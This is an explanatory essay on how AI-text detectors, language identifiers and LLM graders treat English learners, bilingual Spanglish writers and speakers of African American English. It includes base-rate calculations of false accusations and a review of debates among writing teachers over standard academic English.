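Few detector studies use schools' own records of who is an English learner. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) does, and it tested four open detectors on persuasive essays by US students. All four had lower recall for English learners than for other students. The gap was widest for Desklib, which had a recall of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students.

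Desklib wrongly flagged 23 percent of the learners' essays and 15 percent of the others, if recall here means the share of human essays that a detector correctly identifies as human. The paper doesn't make that clear, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. For example, one F1 score is lower than both the precision and the recall it averages. The researchers also work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own detector. The result is too weak to do much more than justify a better test.

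Basu and colleagues also tested messages in AAE and Singapore English. All four detectors had lower recall for both than for standard American English. With Desklib, recall was 0.20 for AAE and 0.35 for standard American English. The AAE texts were tweets, which are too short for most detectors to judge, so these results provide little evidence about essays with AAE grammar. Turnitin's and Pangram's tests compare native with second-language writers, and AAE speakers count as native, so a detector could pass both tests and still be unfair to AAE speakers.

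According to the companies that sell them, at least two commercial detectors no longer seem to wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native writers in essays of 300 words or more. The gap remains in short texts, in Plagramme's results on English exam essays, and in some free, downloadable detectors.

### How many accusations are false?

A false-positive rate is easy to misread, because it doesn't give the chance that a flagged student is innocent. That also depends on how many essays really are machine-written and how many of those the detector catches:

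share of accusations that are false = (1 − m)f / [(1 − m)f + md]

where m is the share of essays that are machine-written, f is the false-positive rate and d is the share of machine-written essays that the detector flags.

Suppose a university collects 1,000 essays from native speakers and 1,000 from second-language writers, and 10 percent of each group's essays are machine-written. A detector catches 80 percent of the machine-written essays in each group. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the native speakers' honest essays and 10 percent of the second-language writers'. The university accuses everyone the detector flags.

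| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest essays | 900 | 900 |
| Honest essays flagged | 9 | 90 |
| Machine-written essays flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Accusations | 89 | 170 |
| Share of accusations that are false | 10% | 53% |

When a detector flags an essay, a native English writer probably used AI, but the odds are only about even for a non-native writer. Teachers can't see this difference in the result on their screen.

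The share of accusations against second-language writers that would be false varies widely with the detector's measured false-positive rate. If the other assumptions stay the same, 87 percent would be false at the 61 percent rate reported by Liang and colleagues, and 72 percent at Plagramme's 23 percent rate. At Turnitin's 1.4 percent rate, 14 percent would be false, compared with 13 percent for native speakers. At Pangram's rate, less than half a percent would be false.

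The assumption that 10 percent of essays are machine-written is roughly in line with a UK survey. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) reports that 12 percent of undergraduates there put AI-generated text straight into assessed work in 2026, up from 3 percent in 2024. If second-language writers did this more than others, a smaller share of the accusations against them would be false. In the invented example, doubling the proportion of their essays that are machine-written to 20 percent lowers the share of false accusations from 53 to 33 percent. An honest student in the group would still face a one-in-ten risk of being wrongly flagged with every essay.

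When a second detector also flags an essay, its agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if detectors made mistakes independently. All seven detectors tested in 2023 flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, whereas independent mistakes would have led them to agree on about three. Because detectors tend to misjudge the same writers, a student with a plain style may be accused several times a year, each time with apparent confirmation from another detector.

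### Accusations and what universities have done

Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10 percent of US teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. These self-reports don't show whether the accusations came from a detector, a teacher's suspicion or both.

Even if a detector has the same error rate for all students, non-native speakers can be wrongly flagged more often because teachers check their work more often. Emi warns that a teacher may be readier to check the work of non-native speakers. If a teacher checks every essay by an international student but only one in ten of the others, an honest international student is ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest classmate.

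Detectors also wrongly flag professional writers. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (October 2026) described Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told McGraw that several detectors had flagged a writing sample as machine-written, though she had written all of it. McGraw has since changed her writing style, much as Esther Airemionkhale, the Nigerian researcher, gave up *delve*. A false flag is more serious for a student on a visa who faces a misconduct hearing than for an established writer who loses a small job.

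Some universities decided early that detectors weren't worth the risk. Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Do recounts that it had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, so even a 1 percent error rate would have meant around 750 wrongly flagged papers, or slightly fewer if some were machine-written. Several other US universities also moved away from detectors around that time, and Chambers and Kelley write that many major universities in the US and UK now caution their staff against them.

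Do, who runs an education technology company, argues that a detector score may justify a closer look but should never be enough for a verdict, and that universities should publish the error rate they assume. Turnitin, which sells a detector, tells teachers to use the score to start a conversation with the student, so a university would find it hard to defend treating the score as proof.

Watermarking could identify machine-written text however plain or ornate its English is. A chatbot's developer makes it slightly favour certain tokens, and a program that can identify those tokens later detects the pattern. But this works only for chatbots whose developers take part, so a text without a watermark could still be machine-written. According to Chambers and Kelley, OpenAI has held back such a tool, saying that it might stigmatize the use of AI by non-native speakers and others who rely on it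 to improve their writing.

Even an excellent detector can't settle some cases. For example, a multilingual student may write an essay alone and then ask a chatbot to correct the English, and the chatbot may rewrite half the sentences. Hao writes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify texts of such mixed origin. Plagramme flagged 4 percent of Czech thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 but 11 percent of those from 2023 to 2025, and some of that increase may well come from students who wanted only a proofreader. Whether they did anything wrong depends on what their university allowed.

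## What is digital mono-languaging, and can tools handle mixed-language writing?

Digital mono-languaging is the pressure digital tools put on people to use one language, or one standard form, at a time. Tan and colleagues take the term from a 2024 article by Gammelgaard and colleagues, *Decolonizing language resources in the human-machine era*. The term is still rare, but its parts are familiar to linguists. Some linguists prefer to talk about *languaging*, the activity of using whatever words and gestures a person has, because the noun *language* suggests a finished system with clear boundaries. Mono-languaging would then mean using only one of the languages a person knows, and *digital* refers to the software that encourages this.

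"Digital mono-languaging" can cover several problems. A chatbot may barely work in a student's first language. It may reply in standard English whatever variety of English the student uses, as most models do. Or it may work well in both Spanish and English but treat a sentence that mixes them as a mistake. These problems need different remedies. More training text in Javanese would help a student from Java, but it wouldn't help a bilingual student in Texas whose science answer starts in English and ends in Spanish.

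### Why software keeps languages apart

Schneider (2022), in *Multilingualism and AI*, traces the habit of separating languages to print. Schneider argues that no nation has ever really been monolingual, but that printers, dictionaries and schools spread one spelling and one grammar across whole countries until a language looked like a countable object. Developers inherited this idea. They collect text that they consider to be in one language and build a tool from it, so the tool produces one language. As of 2022, Schneider wrote, all language tools had been designed to produce monolingual output.

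The effect may reinforce itself. Schneider draws on interviews with six Turkish speakers in Germany, some of whom used voice assistants in English because they worked better in English. Companies record how people use these tools and add the recordings to their data, so English gains more data than Turkish and the English version improves faster. This is plausible, though six interviews can't show how large the effect is.

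In Schneider's account, companies want a product that works well enough to sell, and they will add a language if it is profitable. Schneider doesn't accuse them of wanting everyone to speak properly, or liken them to governments that promoted standard languages to create uniform nations. Schneider also grants that the technology supports multilingualism "in a certain sense".

Markl (2025), in *Defining language and managing its use*, makes the stronger claim that language technology is itself a kind of language management. The linguist Bernard Spolsky used this term for any specific effort to change how people use language, as distinct from how they actually use it and what they believe about it. Some of Markl's examples clearly fit this definition, such as call-centre software that scores employees on empathy and speaking pace during a call, and Grammarly, which lets a company define a house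 tone and track whether its staff use it.

Apple's voice assistant Siri is a less obvious example. In autumn 2025, its users could choose from about 40 language varieties, most of them European in origin. They could speak American English and hear a reply in an Australian voice, but they couldn't speak English and get an answer in German. Markl quotes a user in Germany who had set Siri to Turkish and asked for directions to Radolfzell, a German town. Siri opened Uzungöl, a place in Turkey.

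Since 2024, people who select "English (India)" have been able to mix English with any of nine Indian languages and get replies in English, Hindi or a mixture. So the one-language setting is a design choice rather than a technical necessity. Markl found no option to mix languages outside India, although the United States has tens of millions of Spanish speakers.

A language menu may not count as "management", because Spolsky's definition requires an effort to change people's habits, and a designer who lists one language per line may not have thought about bilinguals. Markl argues that tools police language whatever their designers intended. That is a claim about effects, but Markl's evidence is mostly marketing pages and screenshots, which show how companies want people to use a product. Markl acknowledges this limit and adds that it is unclear whether schools use such tools to monitor students'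 and teachers' language.

Other scholars had raised the general problem earlier. The 2020 workshop Disrupting Digital Monolingualism, described by the modern languages research programme Language Acts and Worldmaking, examined how languages and translation might disrupt the mainly English-speaking model behind digital culture. In *Editors’ Gloss*, Adema, Arbuckle and Ortega mention that workshop while discussing academic publishing, and argue that even a setting where English, French and Spanish coexist preserves an imperial ranking of languages. The word *decolonizing* in the title by Gammelgaard and colleagues belongs to the same discussion. Such critics would not be satisfied with a Spanish option added to an English-language product.

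### Code-switching or translanguaging?

Code-switching means alternating between languages or varieties in one conversation, text or sentence. Translanguaging means drawing on all of one's languages together. The term originated in Wales in the 1990s, when the educator Cen Williams used a Welsh version of it for lessons in which pupils might read in one language and write in the other.

Many people use "code-switching" and "translanguaging" interchangeably, but others think the difference matters a great deal. Ofelia García and other theorists of translanguaging argue that named languages such as Spanish and English are social and political categories, while a bilingual person has a single store of words and structures. In their view, saying that this person "switches codes" describes them from the outside, using those categories.

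Defenders of code-switching research, such as the linguist Jeff MacSwan, reply that mixing has its own grammar. Spanish–English bilinguals generally accept *Mis amigos want to vote* ("my friends want to vote") but tend to reject *Ellos want to vote* ("they want to vote"), even though both switch languages between the subject and the verb. This difference is hard to explain if bilinguals draw on one undivided store. García's side can answer that a single store may have internal rules, so such judgments don't settle the matter. MacSwan himself proposes a compromise in which a bilingual's languages share a good deal but also have separate parts.

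Both sides agree that mixing languages is a skill and not a sign of confusion, so teachers can mostly ignore this dispute, but it matters more to programmers. If the code-switching view is right, a program could reasonably label each word as Spanish or English and apply the right rules to it. On García's view, those labels impose a division that the student didn't make.

### What happens to a bilingual answer

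Suppose a seventh-grader has to explain why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, and writes:

> The metal spoon is not colder, pero se siente más fría porque el metal conducts heat away from your hand más rápido.

The Spanish parts mean "but it feels colder because" and "faster", and the physics is right. *Fría* has the correct feminine ending to agree with *cuchara* (spoon), even though *cuchara* doesn't appear in the sentence.

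The student types this into an invented but fairly ordinary classroom product:

1. The interface has a menu offering English or Spanish. The student's choice sets the buttons, the dictionary and the language of the feedback, and there is no option for both.
2. A language identifier, a small program that guesses what language a text is in, labels the answer as English.
3. The spell-checker therefore uses its English dictionary and underlines most of the nine Spanish words. With the Spanish dictionary, it would underline most of the English ones.
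4. The product sends the answer to a language model with the instruction "Grade this English answer". The model can probably read the Spanish, but the instruction implies that the Spanish is out of place.
5. The rubric gives three points for the science and one for "clear, correct English". The answer loses the last point, whatever the model makes of the science.
6. The report tells the teacher that the student made several spelling errors and should practise vocabulary. Nothing in it mentions that the student used *conducts* correctly.

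The loss could be worse if the model gave the Spanish little weight. The English parts alone are *The metal spoon is not colder* and *conducts heat away from your hand*. The words for "because" and "faster" are in Spanish, so the English parts give two facts about the spoon but don't explain why it feels colder than wood.

The language identifier can also be very confident and quite misleading. A simple one compares how likely each word is in each language and multiplies the results. If it considers the two languages equally likely at the start, then

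odds of English over Spanish = [P(w₁ | English) / P(w₁ | Spanish)] × … × [P(wₙ | English) / P(wₙ | Spanish)]

where w₁ to wₙ are the words of the answer. Say that every English word is ten times as likely in English text as in Spanish, and the reverse for every Spanish word. The answer has 11 English words, 9 Spanish ones and *metal* twice, which is spelled the same in both and changes nothing. Nine words on each side cancel out, and the two extra English words give odds of 10 × 10, or 100 to 1. The program is 99 percent sure that the answer is in English.

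If the student had written *de tu mano* instead of *from your hand*, the answer would have 8 English words and 12 Spanish ones, and the program would label it Spanish with 99.99 percent confidence. Neither figure measures whether the text contains only one language. Better identifiers can report several languages or label each word, but a product can't use those results if its database stores only one language per answer.

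If the company labels every such answer as English, its figures will show no mixed-language answers, and it will see no reason to build a setting for students who mix languages. Schneider's feedback loop could work this way even if nobody at the company had an opinion about Spanish.

Using a model that reads both languages perfectly wouldn't fix the problems with the menu, the dictionary, the rubric or the report. It's hard to know how many real products resemble the invented one, since most vendors don't publish their prompts.

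At least one research system instead splits the task between a language model and a program that uses lookup tables. *Separating Math Errors from Language Barriers* describes this software for maths answers. The program runs first and finds Spanish words, everyday conversational vocabulary, and spellings that reflect a Spanish speaker's pronunciation, such as *tree* for *three*. The language model then has a narrower job, which includes working out what mathematical claim the student is making. The software can therefore report to a teacher that the maths is right and the wording shows the influence of Spanish.

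Lookup tables are crude, though, because *tree* for *three* is also a common typing error, and many native speakers in Ireland and the Caribbean pronounce the words alike. The paper also found that a prompting method that suits one model may not suit another of similar size, so a school that changed models would have to check the system again.

### Grading Spanglish

The most direct test of graders on mixed-language writing is in *Improving Bilingual Capabilities of Language Models to Support Diverse Linguistic Practices* (Syamkumar, Tseng and colleagues, 2024). Two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral NeMo with 12 billion, marked one-sentence answers to science and social science questions for grades 6 to 10 as acceptable or unacceptable. Each answer existed in English, Spanish and Spanglish, a mix of the two.

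The answers came from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than from students. It wrote the questions and the English answers, then translated the answers into the other two versions. Its first attempts at unacceptable answers were unrealistic and so short that a grader could have done well by looking at length alone, so the researchers asked for subtler mistakes and similar lengths. Two bilingual annotators checked samples of the Spanglish and, on average, judged 96.7 percent of it accurate and 98.7 percent natural, meaning they could imagine a bilingual person saying it.

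That second figure counts against the strongest form of Schneider's claim. By 2024, a commercial model could produce mixed language that bilinguals found natural when asked. Monolingual output had become a matter of what models and products do by default.

Syamkumar and colleagues measured the graders with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. For a grader that gives only two grades, it comes down to an average:

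AUC = (share of acceptable answers accepted + share of unacceptable answers rejected) / 2

Before any extra training, the scores were as follows.

| Model | English | Spanish | Spanglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

If the formula for two grades applies, Llama misjudged roughly one English answer in ten and one Spanglish answer in four.

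Both models scored lower on Spanglish than on either English or Spanish, so the mixing itself seems to have caused difficulty. If weaker Spanish were the only cause, the Spanglish scores should have fallen between the English and Spanish ones. The annotators found few faults in the translations, so poor translation is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

AUC doesn't show which mistakes the models made, and students would care more about that than about the average. A grader that accepts 60 percent of good Spanglish answers and rejects 88 percent of bad ones scores 0.74, as does one that accepts 88 percent of the good ones and rejects 60 percent of the bad. A bilingual student who understands the science has a 40 percent chance of being marked wrong by the first grader and a 12 percent chance with the second, whose main problem is that it misses misunderstandings.

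### What 150 examples changed

The easiest remedy was to put three graded Spanglish examples in the prompt, which raised Llama's score on Spanglish from 0.74 to 0.80 and NeMo's from 0.69 to 0.85. Fine-tuning on 150 graded Spanglish answers raised the scores to 0.94 and 0.95.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the same questions and answers in different languages, always with 150 examples, and tested each version on all three kinds of answer.

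| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on | English | Spanish | Spanglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.895 | 0.830 | 0.740 |
| English | 0.964 | 0.926 | 0.766 |
| Spanish | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.842 |
| Spanglish | 0.970 | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| 100 English, 50 Spanglish | 0.971 | 0.956 | 0.937 |

The model graded Spanish almost as well after training on English as it did after training on Spanish. Evidently, much of what it learned was what counts as an acceptable answer, and this carried over from English to Spanish. It hardly carried over to Spanglish, where the score rose by only 0.026. A developer who tested the English-trained model separately in English and in Spanish would get excellent results and wouldn't discover that it failed on writing that mixes them.

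Training on fifty mixed-language examples closed nearly all of the gap without lowering performance in English or Spanish. Spanglish training gave slightly better results on English answers, 0.970 against 0.964, but that difference could easily be chance. A school district could collect fifty real answers from bilingual students in a week or two.

The same improvement is not guaranteed, though, because the training and test answers all came from Claude, and the fine-tuned models may partly have learned how Claude writes a wrong answer. Real seventh-graders also misspell words in both languages, leave sentences unfinished and make mistakes that nobody planned. Syamkumar and colleagues say the pattern needs confirming with real student writing.

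The baseline scores are also out of date. Both models were small even in 2024, and the researchers chose them partly because a school can run them on its own computers without sending student data to a company. Their paper cites work from that period that found GPT-4 more robust on mixed text than earlier models. Today's leading models very probably score much higher than 0.74 when grading clean Spanglish. A school that uses a small model for privacy has more reason to run its own test.

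More capable models can still give strange results on mixed text, as GPT-4o did when Meng and colleagues put Spanish words into essays at random. But bilinguals switch languages at certain points in a sentence and not at others, as MacSwan's examples show, so we can learn little from that test about how GPT-4o would treat a bilingual student's essay.

Real writing also raises the question of who decides what a student meant, which AUC doesn't measure. To explore this question, Barron, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models Using Linguistic Variations in Multilingual Learners’ Writing*, asked teachers about variations common in multilingual learners' writing and assessed how Llama 3.1 responded to the same variations. They argue that bilingual educators should help evaluate such models, using translanguaging as the framework.

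This makes sense for an answer like the one about the spoon. A teacher who knows both languages sees at once that *más rápido* completes the comparison. The teacher may also know whether the student could have written *faster* and chose not to, which no amount of reading Spanish will reveal to a model. But teachers don't all interpret the same sentence alike, so a standard based on their judgment needs more than one of them. (Whether a mixed answer should earn full credit in an English class is a separate question from whether a grader understands it.)

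### What multilingual models make possible

The models that grade Spanglish unreliably can also explain photosynthesis in Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese and answer as many follow-up questions as the student has. Earlier classroom software could offer at most translated menus and stock messages. A grammar checker could underline *writed*, but it couldn't discuss in Mandarin why English uses *wrote*.

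For a student who arrived in the country last month, this may matter more than anything a detector or a grader does. The student can use Spanish to read the assignment and argue with the chatbot about heat and metal, then ask which English words the teacher will expect. A parent can read the teacher's comments in translation. Schneider, though critical, lists similar benefits, including translation apps that migrants use on their journeys and tools that help people fill in government forms in a language they don't speak.

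In the essay *We Should Promote GenAI Writing Tools for Linguistic Equity*, Lindberg (2025) argues that chatbots can level the academic playing field for students who have English as an additional language, and that writing centres should help students use them well. Sun (2026), in *Resisting Homogenization in EAL Writing Education*, used screen recordings, drafts and interviews to study Chinese students writing in English, and found some evidence that AI made their writing more fluent and efficient. Sun weighs these gains against preserving linguistic and cultural diversity, and the title shows that Sun is more worried about losing that diversity.

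A case study like Sun's can show how gains and losses occur in the same piece of writing, but not how often they do. For many newcomers, the alternative to an English-centred chatbot is an English worksheet and a teacher who speaks no Spanish. Critics of mono-languaging sometimes write as if the alternative were a classroom that welcomes every language.

The benefit is also distributed very unevenly. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) compares Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000. Javanese has a minimal presence on the platforms that matter most for training language models, while Icelandic has a disproportionately large one, so the number of speakers doesn't determine a language's presence online. The paper also cites 2022 research on 143 digital platforms, which found full support for only 33 languages, or 0.4 percent of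 the total. These counts are a few years old, and coverage has grown since.

Existing support for a language may also be poor. *Digitally-disadvantaged languages* (Zaugg, Hossain and Molloy, 2022) applies that term to languages whose speakers face gaps in digital support, badly designed tools that damage the language or its writing system, and a particular exposure to surveillance. Most English learners in American schools speak Spanish at home, which is one of the better-supported languages. But a teenager from Guatemala who grew up speaking Mam, a Mayan language, may well find that the chatbot addresses them in Spanish, a second language that the school assumes is their first.

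Some researchers now test educational uses of language models in several languages. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) compares models on four tasks, including identifying a student's misconception. The researchers excluded purely notational tasks, such as solving an equation, because these look the same in every language, and they required measures that are comparable across languages. A school can use this kind of comparison to check whether a tutor that works in English also works in another language. But the English-trained grader described above would pass in both English and Spanish, so a separate test is needed for students who use both at once.

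This is also why the counter-case doesn't fully refute the critics. A chatbot that replies in perfect Spanish to Spanish and in perfect English to English is multilingual, but it can still push students to keep the two languages apart. Schneider makes the same distinction in a note about translation models, which contain several languages without supporting people who combine them. The counter-case does show that the pressure can be slight. A student typing freely to a chatbot can mix languages and probably get a sensible answer, while one who must go through a menu, a dictionary and a rubric has much less freedom.

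Not every bilingual student will want the software to reply in mixed language. One Turkish speaker in the interviews Schneider discusses found Siri's Turkish "perverted" and switched it to British English, which he associated with Apple and *Star Trek*. Schneider reads this as a sign of how closely people connect advanced technology with the English-speaking world. His choice may also reflect ordinary taste, like that of the rater from Singapore who found a chatbot's exaggerated imitation cringeworthy. A grader has to understand *más rápido*, but it doesn't have to imitate the student's writing and can reply in whichever language the student prefers.

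## Should writing tools hold students to standard academic English?

A model may understand a student's English perfectly well and still need a rule for what to do about it. Take this invented paragraph from a ninth-grader's history essay on the Montgomery bus boycott:

> The boycott work because people was already organized. The Women's Political Council been talking about one before Rosa Parks got arrested, and Jo Ann Robinson print the flyers that same night. So when a textbook say one tired woman started it, it leave out the planning.

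The history is accurate. Robinson's group had warned the mayor about a boycott in 1954, and she spent the night after the arrest printing tens of thousands of flyers. But six of the eight verbs break the rules in a standard English handbook. A writing tool could correct them, point them out or leave them alone.

Writing teachers have argued for more than fifty years about whether to hold students to standard academic English. Most of their main texts predate chatbots, so applying them to software takes some inference.

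### Rules that nobody explains

In the 1970s Lisa Delpit, a Black American educator, taught in a Philadelphia school where 60 percent of the children were poor and Black and 40 percent were well-off and white. She threw out the desks and set up learning stations. Her white students advanced quickly, while her Black students learned more slowly. In *Skills and Other Dilemmas of a Progressive Black Educator*, Delpit (1986) writes that her Black students' reading and writing improved as her teaching became more traditional, though they still lagged behind. Years later a friend who taught Black teenagers complained to her about a fashionable method that put fluency before correctness. The friend said her students already wrote rap songs all the time, and that one brilliant boy needed "skills, not fluency" because he couldn't get the test score required for college.

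Delpit builds a theory from this experience in *Lisa Delpit on Power and Pedagogy*, a set of extracts from a 1988 article. Schools and workplaces have a "culture of power", with rules for talking, writing, dressing and behaving. Middle-class children learn these rules at home. Other children can learn them too, more easily if somebody states them. A teacher who holds students to the rules without stating them is keeping the rules secret. One Black doctoral student had a white writing instructor who had students edit one another's papers, and the student thought the instructor was "a fool who couldn't teach and didn't want to try".

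Delpit's evidence comes from her own teaching experience. She had no comparison class, and most teachers get better over six years whatever their method. But her main claim, that explicit rules are easier to learn than hidden ones, is modest and hard to dispute.

On this view, silently correcting the Montgomery essay would be a poor choice, because the student would see *print* changed to *printed* without learning why. Saying nothing would also fail to teach the rule. The tool should explain that standard English usually marks the past with *-ed*, point to *print* in the student's own sentence, and let the student make the change. Delpit rejects drills separated from real writing and wants students to learn that the rules are arbitrary and reflect who has power.

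She is less clear about how often to correct students. In graduate school she learned that people pick up a new dialect mainly by talking with its speakers, and that constant correction works less well. Yet her mother and the nuns at her school corrected her constantly, and she learned standard English.

### Home English and school English

A second position, which scholars call appropriateness, is that every variety of English is legitimate but each suits some settings better than others. In practice, a teacher puts *people was* beside *people were*, explains the pattern in each, and asks the student to use the second in school. Rebecca Wheeler and Rachel Swords recommend this method in a 2006 textbook for teachers. They call it code-switching, but here the term means replacing one variety with another rather than alternating between them.

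Delpit would agree with most of the lesson, but for a different reason. She wants students to use standard English in school, whether or not it suits the setting, so that they gain access to power.

Appropriateness is probably the easiest position to build into software. A student could choose "history essay" or "dialogue in a story", and the tool would flag *people was* in the first and ignore it in the second. But it would need to label what it flags accurately. Calling *people was* "informal" would confuse variety with register, since an AAE speaker may well say it in a sermon or at a funeral.

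The linguist Jennifer Leeman objects to telling students that their English is fine at home but inappropriate at school, because this makes a rule sound like a neutral description. Calling *were* appropriate for history essays obscures the fact that somebody decided to require it. *Undoing Appropriateness* (Flores and Rosa, 2015) takes up her objection.

### Errors that only the listener hears

Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa go further, arguing that listeners often judge racialized speakers (people whom society sorts and ranks by race) as deficient whatever they say. They attribute this to a "white listening subject", a way of hearing that institutions and people of any race can adopt. If they are right, students can master the standard and still not get credit for it.

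Their most striking example comes from H. Samy Alim's research at a mostly Black high school near San Francisco. A teacher there said that one of her few goals for the year was to stop students from saying "he was" and "she was", which are both standard English. When Alim suggested that she meant "they was", she agreed, but then complained again that students thought "she was" was correct. Another example is Estela, a Mexican American doctoral student in Spanish literature. Some of her professors called her Spanish limited but could give few details when asked. Most agreed that her written work was competent.

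Each example is about one person and could have other explanations. The teacher may have been confused about grammar, and Estela's professors may have noticed real features of her speech without being able to name them. Experiments that hold the language constant are better evidence. *Marked Pedagogies* ran such an experiment on language models and found that they gave the same essay different feedback when the prompt described its writer as Hispanic.

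Flores and Rosa deny that teaching standard English will remove racial hierarchy. They don't tell racialized students to avoid it, and they set aside whether using it is a sensible way to cope. Delpit claims less than they seem to attribute to her, and a student may gain something from the standard even if prejudice remains. Flores and Rosa's argument is also weaker for anonymous writing. An examiner who sees only a candidate number can't react to the writer's face or voice, so changing *was* to *were* probably does help.

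Their article therefore gives a toolmaker little guidance on the six verbs, but it does suggest a way to check the tool, by submitting the same essay with different descriptions of the writer and comparing the results. In *Rethinking Language Barriers & Social Justice from a Raciolinguistic Perspective*, Rosa and Flores (2023) argue that supporters of assimilation and supporters of pluralism both make the mistake of treating language by itself as the thing to fix.

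### Mixing varieties on purpose

In *Nah, We Straight* (2009), the writing scholar Vershawn Ashanti Young objects to keeping the varieties apart at all. Young compares code-switching lessons to the "separate but equal" doctrine that the US Supreme Court upheld in 1896, because teachers call the two varieties equal but allow only one of them in the places that confer status. Young doesn't accuse these teachers of intending racism, but thinks they are training students to cope with it when they should be attacking it.

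Young's alternative is code-meshing, which means blending language varieties in the same speech or essay, or "copping enough standard English to really make yo' AAE be Da Bomb". Young would allow this in student papers as well as political speeches.

The comparison with segregation is partly right. Segregation laws excluded people whatever they did, whereas any student can learn to write *were*. But the work falls unequally, because some children grow up saying *were* and others have to replace a form that their families use every day. (Young also says that nobody can make music on only the white keys of a piano, which would surprise anyone who has played a beginner's piece in C major.)

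Code-meshing also requires a command of both varieties. Young's own article is mostly in standard English, with AAE at well-chosen moments. Suresh Canagarajah, who has done much to develop the idea for multilingual writers, argued in a 2006 article on world Englishes that knowing only the vernacular isn't enough for minority students, because they need the dominant forms to blend them with their own. Code-meshing is therefore closer to Delpit's position than the argument over code-switching suggests. Its supporters disagree with her mostly about what the finished essay may look like.

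For the Montgomery essay, a tool would have to find out which forms the student chose deliberately. *Been talking* might be worth keeping. In AAE, an unstressed *been* means roughly "had been", while a stressed one means that something had been going on for a long time, which would strengthen the argument about planning. The student is less likely to have chosen *it leave out* for effect. A tool can't tell from the page which forms were deliberate, so it would have to ask, and many ninth-graders wouldn't have an answer ready. Readers assume that a professor who writes *been talking* knows the standard form, but may not assume this about a fourteen-year-old.

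### What the writing teachers' organization said

The Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), the US organization of college writing teachers, has issued several statements on language variety. The two most relevant here date from 1974 and 2020. *Students' Right to Their Own Language* (1974) affirms students' right to "their own patterns and varieties of language" and calls a single standard American dialect a myth. It says that calling any dialect unacceptable is an attempt by one social group to dominate another. Members passed the resolution by 79 votes to 20 at a business meeting.

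The explanatory statement published with the resolution is more cautious. It calls the written standard "edited American English" and tells teachers to inform students that jobs involving formal writing will require it. The statement says that students who want to write edited American English should learn its forms as additional options. It also says that teachers should persuade students that spelling and usage matter less than content, and should ask their colleagues whether an essay is really worthless because it contains *she don't*.

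The committee also noted that businesses had secretaries to fix an executive's prose, and that a magazine for radio amateurs offered to "pretty up the words" of anybody with a good idea. It saw correctness as a final step that others could handle, supplying "the cosmetic features of polite discourse" when needed. In 1974 this help was available mainly to executives, scientists and people who wrote for such magazines. Every student with a phone can now get it from a chatbot, which makes the committee's view much more practical. Delpit would object that the student still doesn't learn the rule.

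The committee got some of the linguistics wrong. It held that dialects differ only on the surface and not in meaning, and it treated *he be* as simply another dialect's version of *he is*. But the habitual *be* of AAE has a different meaning, so a tool built on the committee's view would change what some sentences mean when it was supposed to correct only their grammar.

The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), CCCC's parent body, passed its own version later in 1974. NCTE supported students' right to their own language but also asked teachers to give students opportunities to learn the conventions of edited American English.

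During the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a CCCC committee took a much harder line in *This Ain't Another Statement! This is a DEMAND for Black Linguistic Justice!* (2020), which makes five main demands. The first two are that teachers stop treating standard English as the accepted norm and stop teaching Black students to code-switch. The others concern political activism, students' awareness of anti-Black linguistic racism, and the place of Black scholars and perspectives in research and teaching. According to Perryman-Clark's *Does the Universe Tilt to the Side of Linguistic Justice?* (2021), CCCC's executive committee approved the statement, and Young, then CCCC's chair, released it.

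The committee asked whether using standard English would stop anybody from judging Black students by the color of their skin. It plainly would not, and this is Flores and Rosa's argument in brief. But standard English could still help those students, because they may be judged by their language as well as their race, and it could remove the obstacle of language.

The committee also rejected umbrella terms such as *multilingualism* when the subject is Black Language, its name for AAE. Its demands are about Black students and are hard to extend to a newcomer from China who writes *Robinson print the flyers*. That student probably hasn't learned this verb form from a community that uses it and may be eager to drop it.

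### The critics

In 2009, the literary scholar Stanley Fish told writing teachers in *The New York Times* to clear their minds of the 1974 resolution. Young replied the next year with an essay in AAE, excerpted in University of Iowa Libraries' *Should Writers Use They Own English?* (2016). Young wrote that "Black English dont make it own-self oppressed" and that the trouble comes from how people with power view other people's language.

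Jeff Zorn, who taught at Santa Clara University, accepted that the resolution was well meant but thought it encouraged underachievement. In "*Students' Right to Their Own Language*: A Counter-Argument" (2010), Zorn argues that formal standard English remains the academic norm and that students have no right to write it less than excellently. He makes a better argument in a letter, "How to Teach Standard English", where he says that systematic grammar teaching gives students command of revision because they learn what options a sentence offers. A tool based on Zorn's view would mark all six verbs and teach the rule behind each, but it would have to leave the rewriting to the student, since accepting six edits with one click gives no practice in revising.

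The James G. Martin Center's *Disadvantaging Black Students with a Demand for 'Linguistic Justice'* replies to the 2020 demands. It points out that the committee members had mastered standard English themselves and accuses them of denying that students will suffer if teachers abandon it. The first point is fair and would also apply to Young. The second is less certain. The committee told teachers to stop presenting standard English as the norm and as the route to success, and objected to lessons that limit mastery to it, but it never clearly said whether teachers should keep teaching it as one option among several, which is what a school would most need to know.

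Some of this criticism comes from Black scholars, such as Erec Smith, a professor of rhetoric. Smith argues that anti-racist writing instruction can mistake disempowerment for empowerment, according to Barnes's *Book Review—A Critique of Anti-Racism in Rhetoric and Composition*. He accepts that racism exists in universities and describes experiencing it.

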